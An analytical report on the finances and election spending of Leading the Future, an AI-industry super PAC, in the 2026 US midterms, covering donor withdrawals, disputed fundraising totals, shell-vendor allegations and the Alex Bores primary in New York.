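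Staff pressure was probably the main cause of Brockman's June decision, since he announced it to his staff in a message apologizing for the trouble the PAC had caused them. It's less clear that he would have paid the cancelled $25 million if they had kept quiet. Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC that some OpenAI employees fund, said that pressure from inside and outside the company had led to the reversal, but it was created partly to oppose Leading the Future and had an interest in saying so. Hashim and Irwin write that Transformer's own reporting helped fuel the staff backlash, which may be true but also reflects well on their publication.

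Brockman still faced criticism for the first payment after withholding the second. In late October Reuters contrasted his $25 million with a voluntary AI safety agreement he had recently signed on OpenAI's behalf at Trump's request, according to *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a summary on the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance complained that some industry leaders support regulation in public because it is popular while funding candidates who oppose it. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment. The PAC's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, did not address the dispute directly but said the group wanted to support politicians who would work for a strong and responsible national framework.

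### Ron Conway leaves for the second time

In October the PAC also lost the goodwill of its best-known Democratic backer, the investor Ron Conway. Jay Carney, who works for Conway, told Politico that Conway regretted ever giving the PAC money. Carney was President Obama's press secretary and later a senior executive at Amazon, and he now runs policy and communications at Conway's firm, SV Angel (Clarke 2026, *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy*).

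Conway's regret is secondhand, though it comes from Carney, who was authorized to speak for Conway's firm. Carney also had a reason to publicize it. *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* (Legum and Crosby, 2026) reported in September that the AI industry had recently brought him in to rebuild its relations with Democrats. Democrats looked likely to gain seats, and AI executives and companies had given $42 million to MAGA Inc. in the 2026 election cycle alone. Carney's work with Democrats would be easier if his boss had publicly disowned Leading the Future.

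Conway had been through something very similar two years earlier. He had given Fairshake $500,000, according to Moore, and had invested in at least ten crypto companies, including Coinbase. In August 2024, he was due to discuss Democratic lawmakers' views on digital assets with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The day before the meeting, he learned that Fairshake's network would back Sherrod Brown's Republican opponent. *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024) quotes an email he sent to his allies, which Politico had obtained. He called the decision a "slap in the face" to Schumer and to himself, asked how "shortsighted and stupid" they could be, and complained in capital letters that nobody had warned him. He said he was finished with the group because they did not share his values.

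A year later he joined Andreessen and Horowitz in supporting Leading the Future, which Vlasto helped lead. He knew all three through Fairshake, so he had reason to know what he was joining. Perhaps he thought AI would be less partisan than crypto, or that a new group would consult him more.

Hashim and Irwin think that Leading the Future repeated Fairshake's mistake by courting donors from both parties and then alienating them with partisan moves. They don't say which moves upset Conway. The comparison also complicates their argument, because Fairshake easily survived his departure. His $500,000 was a tiny part of its money, and it later expanded its campaign against Brown. His gift to Leading the Future cannot have been large by the end of 2025 either, since he was among donors who had together given less than $1 million. He was more valuable to both groups as evidence that a prominent Democrat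 approved of them than as a source of money.

### Why bipartisan fundraising is fragile

A super PAC that wants to influence both parties has to help some Republicans and some Democrats, and each time it does so in a general election, it works against the other party's candidate. A donor who cares only about AI policy can accept this, but most large political donors also care about other things, including which party controls the Senate. To Conway, a Republican senator with good views on crypto was still a vote for a Republican majority.

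Splitting the money between party affiliates does little to solve this, because a donor to the lead committee still funds both parties. A Democrat who gave Leading the Future $1 million could expect much of it to help Republicans. The donor could avoid this by giving directly to Think Big, the Democratic affiliate, but then the lead committee could not move the money wherever a threat would be most useful.

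The Fairshake model depends on that freedom, but each attack that makes the threat believable also gives some donor a reason to leave. Fairshake could do without Conway because Coinbase and Ripple kept paying. They needed crypto legislation whichever party was in power, and they could justify the donations as an ordinary business expense.

Leading the Future had fewer donors of that kind. OpenAI refused to give, Anthropic was funding the opposition, and Meta had announced its own super PAC in California. The group depended on a few rich individuals, each of whom had other loyalties. Conway was loyal to his party. Party loyalty doesn't seem to have been the problem for Brockman, who was already a major donor to Trump's super PAC. But he needed the cooperation of employees who could easily find work at a competitor, and many of them wanted stricter rules for their own industry. An investor's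 staff would have much less power to stop a donation.

The donors also began to want different things from the PAC. In addition to SB 315, OpenAI praised the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 as models for federal law. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. Transformer argued in June that every step OpenAI took toward stronger safety standards moved it further from Andreessen Horowitz and made it harder for Leading the Future to please both. The PAC's belated endorsements of state laws did not bring in Brockman's money.

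### A quarter without donations

In their reports due on October 15, Leading the Future and its new affiliate, Building the Future, disclosed no new donations from July through September. A PAC's money is most useful in the months before an election, and a group that hopes to intimidate politicians wants to be seen raising more, as Fairshake was in 2024.

The loss of other donors may have an innocent explanation. Andreessen and Horowitz had already paid everything they pledged, and the PAC still had money to spend, so its leaders may not have asked for more. Donors could also have given to Build American AI, which doesn't have to name them.

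After a year of fundraising, Leading the Future had almost no large donors beyond its original four. Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, argues that the industry's richest figures were holding back because their money might hurt the candidates it was meant to help. That would explain why nobody replaced Brockman's cancelled $25 million, although this motive is inferred from the donors' behavior and they have not stated it themselves.

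Andreessen Horowitz remained a donor, and by June 2026 its two founders had each given $25 million, according to Transformer. Reuters attributes the same $50 million to the founders and the firm together. Under the original plan, they and the Brockmans would have contributed equally. Instead, about two-thirds of the PAC's money came from the firm and the people who run it. The firm had less reason to leave than the other donors, because the PAC's main positions were close to its own and it had used the same method successfully with crypto. Its support kept Leading the Future in business, but a group that had introduced itself as the voice of a whole industry now depended mostly on one investor. Hashim and Irwin expected the remaining donors to regroup after the election with a much more partisan plan for 2028.

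## How much money Leading the Future had

Even without the Brockmans' second payment, Leading the Future's network had received about $76 million from donors by the end of September 2026 and had spent less than half of that on candidates. Published totals ranged from $20 million to more than $140 million, mostly because they measured different things. The table separates what donors pledged, what they paid, what the network spent for or against named candidates, and what it still held.

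| | Main committee | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | More than $100 million (August 2025) | No separate figure |
| Received from donors | $75.1 million (September 30, 2026) | $75.9 million, super PACs only (September 30, 2026) |
| Spent on named candidates | $0 (June 4, 2026) | $28.4 million (October 16, 2026); $37.6 million (early December 2026) |
| Still held | $31.5 million (June 30, 2026) | About $34 million (latest filings as of October 29, 2026) |

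The receipts in the two columns nearly match because almost every donor gave to the main committee. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog filed with the FEC in May, lists two exceptions. Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, the Democratic affiliate, and a company that appears to belong to Lonsdale gave $250,000 to American Mission, the Republican one.

The main committee received its last large gift on February 11, 2026, when Andreessen Horowitz gave a second $25 million, according to Leading the Future's April *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). The committee held $51.1 million at the end of March. It then sent $20 million to its affiliates and had $31.5 million on June 30, as Axios reported, so donors must have given it little or nothing that spring. The quarter without donations that made news in October was therefore the second in a row with little or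 no new money from donors.

### Why the published totals disagree

On January 30, 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. The super PACs' own filings that day showed only $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million on hand, according to Bloomberg Government. NOTUS, which reported the announcement, notes that the nonprofits may have to give the tax authorities only an annual total, so FEC records can't confirm the larger figures.

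The nonprofits probably don't explain the whole gap. If they did, they would have taken in about $74 million. The two cash figures differ by only about $20 million, so the nonprofits would already have spent more than $50 million. That seems unlikely, because Build American AI was three months old at the time and had talked of spending at least $10 million on ads by the spring. More likely, the $125 million included the $50 million that Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans had pledged but not yet paid. That would leave about $24 million for the nonprofits, which fits much better with $20 million in the bank.

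A later announcement supports this reading. In April the group said the network had raised more than $140 million in total, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main committee alone had received $25 million since New Year, so the total should have been at least $150 million if the earlier $125 million had all been cash. The announced totals may therefore have included $25 million from the Brockmans that never arrived.

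Campaign Legal Center also says over $125 million. It may have taken this figure from the PAC, but its own list of donors adds up to almost the same amount because it counts $50 million twice, once as $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and again as $50 million from their firm. Leading the Future's year-end *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) records a single gift from the firm and attributes half of it to each founder. Without the duplicate, the list comes to $75.1 million. Public Citizen gives a lower figure, $50.1 million, because it counts only money from corporations. That matches the gifts from Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity and leaves out the Brockmans.

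Transfers between committees also distort the spending figures. According to Transformer's tracker, the main committee had spent $24.4 million by the end of March, but none of this was independent expenditure. The committee had sent $20 million to Think Big and American Mission, $3 million to a state committee in Florida and $500,000 to Build American AI, and had spent the rest on running costs. Adding the $24.4 million to the affiliates' spending therefore counts the $20 million twice. Citation Needed's figure of $80.8 million for the network's receipts also seems to include a $5 million transfer, since it exceeds the known donations by that amount.

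The affiliates' spending also includes operating costs, which made up $1.7 million of the $6.7 million that Think Big had spent by late April. Figures for total spending are therefore higher than figures for spending on candidates, even for the same date.

The figures' dates often differ too. In mid-October Hashim and Irwin reported that the network had spent $28.4 million and still held over $20 million. The spending figure was nearly up to date, but the cash figure came from the latest periodic reports. Two weeks later, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analyzed the same records for the news site The Intercept. It put the network's cash at $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). Hashim and Irwin's cash figure may cover only the main committee, or it may be a loose minimum.

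The $34 million in cash is consistent with the rest of the accounts. Donors had given the super PACs $75.9 million. The affiliates had paid $38.7 million to two companies that handled nearly all their spending, and the main committee had given at least $3.5 million to Build American AI and the Florida committee. Subtracting these payments from the donations leaves $33.7 million. The match is partly luck, because this calculation ignores interest and some running costs, and the payment totals may include a few weeks after the date of the cash figure.

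A subheading in Stan's article on Brockman refers to "$55.7m in the midterms", which is too high for the network's spending on candidates and too low for its receipts. Spending on candidates had reached only $37.6 million two months later. The figure may include transfers counted as spending, or it may cover several AI groups, since Leading the Future and its rival Public First together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. It is therefore not a reliable total for Leading the Future's election ads.

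### Whether the missing $25 million held the PAC back

Leading the Future did not run out of money in 2026. Think Big spent $8.2 million trying to defeat Alex Bores in a New York primary in June, and the main committee still had $31.5 million at the end of that month. The network's $34 million in the autumn was more than the gift it had lost.

Much of the $34 million probably remained after the election. Hashim and Irwin put the network's spending in the month before their article at about $4.65 million. At that rate, it would have spent roughly $14 million on candidates between mid-September and early December. Even if all of that came out of the $34 million, about $20 million would have been left before overheads. Another $25 million would have made little difference unless the PAC had also changed its plans.

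The missing gift from the Brockmans could have made Leading the Future more cautious even though it had cash to spare. The PAC may have known by June that the Brockmans would not pay, and a group that expects no new donations has a reason to save what it has for the next election. Fairshake could afford to spend most of its fund in 2024 partly because its donors had committed $73 million more by the end of that election.

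The $25 million gift would have paid for three more campaigns as expensive as the $8.2 million one against Bores, raising the total from four (with $34 million) to seven (with $59 million). In the earlier example of deterrence, where 300 legislators back a strict rule, four campaigns would lower each legislator's expected re-election chances by about 0.3 points, and seven would lower them by nearly 0.5. The gift would have made the threat much larger, but even the least committed legislators in that example would only just have been tempted to give in.

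The PAC could have attacked less prominent candidates for less money, but its opponents could spend too. The two AI networks together spent $21.3 million on the Bores race, according to Sledge, so a single contest like it could use up almost as much money as the Brockmans had withheld.

Leading the Future began the election year in a reasonable position compared with Fairshake. Its super PACs entered 2026 with $49.6 million and received another $25 million in February, for a total of about $75 million before subtracting what they spent that winter. Fairshake had $85 million in early February 2024. If the Brockmans had paid on time, Leading the Future would have had more than Fairshake did.

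Leading the Future then fell far behind because Fairshake's donors had kept giving. Fairshake had raised between $169 million and $203 million by the middle of 2024, depending on the estimate. Leading the Future's network had raised about $76 million by the same point in 2026, and the Brockmans' money would have brought that to only $101 million. The PAC would have needed several more gifts as large as the Brockmans' to keep up.

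The difference in spending was just as large. Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million across 50 races, or about $750,000 per race. Fairshake spent about $131 million across 71 races, or $1.8 million per race. It spent more against Sherrod Brown in Ohio alone than Leading the Future's network spent on all its races. Spending the missing $25 million would have closed about a quarter of the gap between the two totals.

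### What donors and candidates could infer

A cancelled gift can also make other donors think the group is a bad investment, and make candidates think it will soon be unable to punish them.

The first effect came too late to explain the PAC's fundraising problems. The press reported Brockman's decision on September 30, the last day of the quarter in which the PAC received nothing, and the PAC had already raised little in the spring. A donor who read the filings closely could have noticed in April that the Brockmans' payment was missing, and people close to the PAC may have known more. But most potential donors were probably staying away for their own reasons. The news about Brockman may have encouraged Conway's office to speak, since Conway's regret became public within two weeks of it, but he had given his money a year earlier.

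Candidates also had little reason to doubt the PAC's threats before the autumn. In July its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that its resources would let it keep building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By the time candidates learned that the Brockmans had stopped giving, Bores had lost his primary and the general election was five weeks away.

The news was more useful to the PAC's opponents. A spokesperson for Public First told The Intercept, "Leading the Future is going dark. Its biggest backers are walking away." This was an exaggeration, because Andreessen Horowitz, the biggest backer, had not left. But Brockman's withdrawal gives members of the next Congress a reason to doubt that anyone will refill the fund before 2028. It probably weakened the PAC's future threats more than its 2026 campaign.

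### Payments through two Delaware companies

The filings show how much the affiliates spent but little about who did the work. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept article, American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to a company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered services including polling, television ads, text messages and consulting. The main committee, by contrast, named its law firm and pollster.

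Lantern and Summit Ridge both registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and use addresses at mail centers in Nevada. In its complaint, Campaign Legal Center alleges that they are shell companies that hide the real vendors. The group found no website for either one and no clients outside the network. By the end of April, Think Big had sent 96.8% of its spending to Lantern, and American Mission had sent 94.4% to Summit Ridge.

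Federal law requires a committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. But in 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list its media firm's subcontractors, because the firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail all three tests and that the super PACs must therefore report whom the companies paid.

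The evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Even according to the complaint, public records don't show whether the companies have their own officers or employees. If they have staff who plan campaigns and hire specialists, the PACs could argue that the companies are genuine contractors.

Earlier cases partly support each side. The FEC penalized Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate, who had paid a phone-bank company through his media firm to hide the phone-bank company's connection to the white supremacist David Duke. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a complaint about another committee's subcontractors. They argued that a committee must name the final recipient only when the company it pays merely passes the money on. Campaign Legal Center disagrees with that reading of the law and challenged the dismissal in court.

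Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* also suggests that vendors may have wanted to stay hidden because they feared criticism for helping to oppose AI regulation, or pressure from politicians who expect consultants to work for only one party. This is speculation, but the second motive would be a particular problem for a network that spends on both parties. Hiding vendors also makes it harder to check whether a super PAC and a campaign are coordinating through a shared consultant.

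Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, though it had earlier told WIRED that its tactics were legal. In late October the FEC still lacked the quorum needed to act on the complaint. Once it has a quorum, the commissioners would first decide whether there is "reason to believe" the PACs broke the law. That finding would only open an investigation.

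## Where the money went, from the primaries to October

By the end of June 2026, Leading the Future had spent about $24 million on primaries. A third of this went toward trying to defeat Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, and most of the rest supported candidates who won. Of the 28 candidates it supported, 26 had finished their primaries by July 9, and 25 of those had won, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). That is a win rate of 96%, compared with the 86% that Public Citizen counted for crypto-backed super PACs in August 2024.

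By this measure Leading the Future was doing better than Fairshake. But a group that mostly supports friendly candidates gives lawmakers little reason to fear crossing it. Bores was the only candidate CNBC listed the group as opposing. Fairshake, by contrast, had spent about 40% of its money on attacks against three well-known critics.

### Friendly candidates in Texas and Utah

American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, was active from the start in Texas, which holds its primaries early. By mid-March it accounted for more than three-quarters of the AI-related PAC spending in the state's congressional races, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Leading the Future had promised to support candidates from both parties, but by then it had helped only Republicans in Texas.

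Think Big, the Democratic affiliate, made a similar investment in Utah, spending about $500,000 in early June on television and streaming ads for Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for the House (FEC, *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, 2026). Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the two affiliates took opposite sides on President Trump. Think Big told voters in Utah that McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission told voters in Texas that Chris Gober, a Republican, was a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI. Public First's affiliates also used contrasting messages about Trump to support a Republican and a Democrat in Texas.

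Ads like these can give the industry allies in Congress, but only if the money changes who wins or what the winner does. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win anyway. Many Republicans already agreed with the PAC. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state AI laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". The choice between two Republicans could still matter, because members of both parties had helped kill the ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025. But Gober's ads would have given a critic of the industry no reason to drop a bill.

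### The Illinois primaries

AI and crypto groups spent almost $20 million on the Illinois Democratic primaries in March 2026 and lost more often than they won. Crypto groups spent most of the money and suffered most of the defeats (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, who won the nomination for an open Senate seat. It also spent nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state representative who had supported bills to regulate both industries, and he won his House primary.

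Fairshake did succeed in another House primary, where it spent more than $800,000 against Robert Peters, a supporter of crypto regulation, and Donna Miller won. Leading the Future lost the same contest, in which Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former House member with a 2013 fraud conviction, and a Public First affiliate spent about $1 million against him. Jackson was the only candidate backed by Leading the Future to lose a primary by July, so the group's record in Illinois was better than the headlines about AI and crypto suggested.

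Still, the results were bad news for Leading the Future, which had copied Fairshake. Stratton and Ford won despite attacks that cost over $12 million in total. Stratton already held statewide office, so a less prominent candidate might not have done as well, but other politicians could now see that Fairshake's targets sometimes win. Ford's victory was especially relevant to AI because he had supported regulating it.

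The ads rarely mentioned crypto or AI and mostly promised to fight Trump and defend liberal policies. This approach had worked well for Fairshake in 2024. In Illinois the spending itself became controversial, and progressive groups complained that corporations were paying to present their favored candidates as fearless progressives. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, thought voters were wary of the technology but had not made up their minds about it.

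### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

New York's 12th Congressional District covers midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. It has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans, so the winner of the Democratic primary almost always takes the seat. Jerry Nadler was retiring after more than three decades in Congress. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes a crowded field that included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican lawyer known for attacking Trump. The two front-runners, Bores and Micah Lasher, were both members of the State Assembly. Lasher had worked for Nadler and for Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, and both men endorsed him.

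Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked for the data company Palantir before he entered the Assembly in 2023. He sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, the act requires large AI developers to report serious incidents and to write safety protocols for preventing "critical harm", such as someone using AI to create a biological or nuclear weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in late 2025 after persuading legislators to weaken the reporting rules and reduce the penalties, which brought it closer to California's law.

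Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted the amended law. It still targeted Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version, according to CNBC. Bores (2026) recalls learning on November 16, 2025 that the group had made him its top enemy and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later, the group raised the amount it was threatening to spend to at least $10 million.

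Of all the PAC's races, this one had the best chance of deterring other legislators. Bores had written one of the strongest state AI laws in the country, and legislators in other states were considering similar bills. The PAC announced its target months in advance and named a sum that few House candidates could match. A bad loss for Bores would have given the sponsors of those bills good reason to worry.

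### What the ads said

Think Big's first ad appeared in December and cost nearly $120,000. A second, in January, cost $326,000 and attacked Bores over his time at Palantir, which has worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The narrator said "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" and "Manhattan is smarter than that." ICE was deeply unpopular among Manhattan Democrats.

Bores sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter that called the ad defamatory. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports that Palantir held a contract with ICE while he worked there, but his campaign said he had no part in it. He said he had quit over Palantir's work for ICE, though that controversy had started well before he left. The ad was based on his actual employment at Palantir, but its central accusation went further than the public evidence.

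The accusation was also a strange one for this PAC to make, because Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to the Republican affiliate, not to Think Big. That was correct but unlikely to impress a Manhattan Democrat who had just learned that a Palantir founder was funding the same network. Dividing the network by party had worked for Fairshake while few people looked into it, but in New York, reporters and Bores himself explained the arrangement to voters.

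The PAC changed its argument once groups linked to Anthropic began to support Bores. A later Think Big ad described him as "bought and sold" by corporate interests, according to Fortune (2026). During one break in a televised debate, three of the five commercials were about him, one against and two in favor. Schlossberg took up the same theme on stage and told Bores he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". The new attack probably hurt Bores more with some voters than the Palantir ads had, because people with an interest in AI really were spending large sums to support him. But it also drew attention to AI money in politics, which was the PAC's own weakness.

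### How much each side spent

By February 19 Think Big had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and the first $450,000 in support from Public First's network was just arriving, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Think Big's total reached nearly $6.5 million by June 8 and finished at $8.2 million, less than the $10 million it had threatened to spend. Bores's supporters spent far more than Think Big did.

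Published totals for the race run from about $20 million to $39 million. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million covers only the two big AI networks, while Rogelberg's $27 million includes every AI-related group that supported Bores, including a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic. The table totals the spending by group.

| Who spent it | Amount | Running total |
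|---|---|---|
| Think Big, against Bores | $8.2 million | $8.2 million |
| Public First's network, for Bores | About $13 million | $21.3 million |
| Larsen's super PAC and others, for Bores | About $6 million | $27 million |
| Bloomberg-funded super PAC, for Lasher | $10 million | $37 million |
| All other outside groups | About $2 million | $39 million |

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives the $13 million figure, and *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) gives the overall total. The amounts for Larsen and other supporters and for all other groups are what remains after subtracting the rest, so they are rough. A week before the vote, Larsen had pledged about $3.5 million, so either he later gave more or other groups made up the difference. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026)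 cites a slightly lower Politico tally of about $18 million total for Bores.

The Democratic race to succeed Jerry Nadler was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to AdImpact data cited in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

On June 23 Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second with 35%, followed by Schlossberg (11%), the public health researcher Nina Schwalbe (7%) and Conway (6%). In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you" on protecting children.

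### Whether Bores's defeat helped the PAC

Leading the Future set out to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost. NOTUS counted his defeat among the group's first victories in a competitive election. Kovacevich argues that such campaigns are partly a message to other politicians. The PAC's message was that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Bores had warned that the spending would deter other legislators. For that to happen, they only had to believe that the ads might have beaten him, as with Fairshake's targets.

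The ads may well have made a difference in a race that Bores lost by only four points. But Lasher was the expected winner, he had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and Bloomberg's money paid for more advertising than Think Big ran against Bores. Any estimate of how Bores would have done without the PAC must also account for the money spent in his favor, much of which was a response to its ads. Public First was formed to counter Leading the Future, and Larsen said he got involved because OpenAI had threatened to punish candidates who wanted regulation.

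This response weakened the message to other politicians. Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much for him as Think Big spent against him. A legislator who studied the race might conclude that an attack by the PAC would attract wealthy supporters, but she couldn't count on it. Bores was a prominent candidate in the country's media capital, and he still faced the ads without much outside help for the first three months. Kovacevich found it hard to foresee another battle like it. An obscure state legislator with a similar bill might face the same attacks without any help.

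Some of Bores's allies think the PAC improved his chances. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation advocacy group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash had carried him to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Bores had said much the same from the beginning. In November 2025 he thanked the PAC for "their partnership in raising up the issue" of AI regulation.

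The single-digit polls are weaker evidence than they look. Leading the Future announced its campaign seven months before the primary, when many voters would not have heard of the less prominent candidates, and Bores would probably have gained some support anyway. Calvin also has a clear interest in telling other politicians that they can survive the PAC's attacks. But the attacks gave Bores national news coverage and a simple story about standing up to Trump's donors, which was likely to be popular in the district. He also finished far ahead of Schlossberg, who had the most famous family in the race. The attacks probably helped him in some ways and hurt him in others, and no published evidence settles which effect was larger.

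Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate. When Axios asked Vlasto about the result, he said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favored a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as an admission that the PAC had not caused the defeat. Vlasto may instead have wanted to avoid provoking the new nominee or reminding voters who had paid for the ads. Either way, the PAC gave up much of the value of the result. In 2024, the crypto industry had been much quicker to advertise its victories.

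The $8.2 million may also have done almost nothing to change how the district's representative would vote on AI. Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, was comfortable with him and said before the vote, "We win either way" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). In the same article, Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, called the district an odd choice for groups friendly to Trump because it was so liberal.

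Keeping Bores out of the House was still worth something to the PAC's donors if he would have been a vocal champion of AI regulation, even though Lasher agreed with him. A member who only votes for regulation threatens the industry less than one who understands the technology, writes the bills and recruits colleagues to support them. Kovacevich pointed out that Public First had wanted to say it had elected such a champion, and it could not.

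Lasher's later behavior is the most direct evidence from this race on whether the PAC's spending deterred politicians from supporting AI regulation. He had watched the PAC spend $8.2 million against Bores, a rival whose views he shared, and he would soon have a vote in Congress. Hashim and Irwin report that by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. He had a very safe seat and Bloomberg's support, so he was harder to frighten than most politicians. But if the campaign against Bores could not make even the winner of that primary more cautious, it gave other politicians little reason to fear the PAC.

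On the same day as the New York primary, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his race for the state Senate. The White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had responded by criticizing AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign. One state race is limited evidence, but it does show that an AI critic could win within the president's own party, where the industry might have expected its threats to work best.

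### The general election up to late October

After New York, the AI super PACs spent much less. Sledge combined FEC spending records with independent forecasters' ratings of how close each race was likely to be, and found that only 5% of the PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The 5% is a share of Sledge's total, which includes the primaries. Most of the primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt, above all the one in New York, so the other 95% did not all go to safe seats. The two big networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Five percent of the combined total is about $3 million.

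By October 26, eight days before the election, Leading the Future alone had spent $7.4 million on general election races, 31% of it on competitive ones, according to Bot Mutiny. The money for competitive races, about $2.3 million, all supported one candidate, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. The remaining $5 million or so went to races that were not close.

The 31% therefore depends on how the ratings site FiftyPlusOne classified one state. If the site had rated South Carolina safe for Republicans, the network's share of spending on competitive races would have been zero. The classification turned out to be sound, since Graham lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

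Even a successful campaign for Graham would have done little to deter other lawmakers, because she was a sitting senator whom the PAC wanted to keep in office. Fairshake's campaign against Sherrod Brown in 2024 had shown every other senator that they could be next. Nothing Leading the Future had done by late October 2026 gave members of Congress a comparable reason to worry about their own seats.

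Some of the spending in safe seats was hard to reconcile with the PAC's aims. Hashim and Irwin found that most of the roughly $4.65 million it had disclosed in the month to mid-October went to uncompetitive races, including $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. They saw this as a sign that the group had strayed far from its original mission. The sum was only about 4% of the month's spending, and the PAC may have valued Moran's views on other questions, such as preemption. But a group that relies on deterrence should avoid rewarding sponsors of the kind of bill it exists to discourage, because other members could conclude that they could support strict AI rules and still receive the industry's help.

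On The Intercept's podcast, Sledge suggested a more sensible motive for supporting safe candidates in general. He said the aim may be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since members who can stop regulation may be as useful as those who can pass laws. Fairshake and the industry PACs in Chamon and Kaplan's study also favored likely winners.

Leading the Future needs Congress to override state AI laws as well as avoid strict federal ones. A few friendly members might be able to block a strict federal law, but overriding state laws takes a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Delay in Congress holds off federal rules that the PAC dislikes, but it also lets states go on passing laws like the RAISE Act, so Rogelberg is only partly right that a slow-moving Congress favors Leading the Future.

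Sledge believes that the networks avoided close races because they saw how far the public had turned against AI. The timing supports him, but Public First cut its spending even more sharply, although it was campaigning for the stricter rules that most voters wanted. It had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by October 26. Perhaps voters had come to distrust AI money whatever it was for, or perhaps both networks had spent so much in New York that they preferred to wait. Leading the Future also had little new money coming in.

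## The rival AI groups and what OpenSecrets said about them

Leading the Future competed in 2026 with several other AI groups, most of which wanted stricter rules than it did. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that KQED's *How AI and Tech Are Changing The Campaign Finance Game* describes as nonpartisan, compiles campaign finance data from federal filings. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a republished NPR article, cites OpenSecrets data showing that AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by the middle of the summer. Leading the Future's network spent $23.5 million of this, and Public First, its largest rival, spent $16.6 million. The remaining $3.2 million or so is close to what Chris Larsen's super PAC spent supporting Alex Bores in New York.

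On October 7, a week after the news that Brockman had cancelled his second gift, Brendan Glavin, the director of insights at OpenSecrets, went on the radio program Marketplace Tech to discuss how AI-focused PACs were trying to influence the elections and AI policy. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) introduced the groups as spending heavily to promote "competing visions for AI policy". This competition is an important difference from crypto, whose largest corporate donors all paid into the same network in 2024. In 2026, people at two of the leading AI companies were funding opposite sides.

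### What the spending data leaves out

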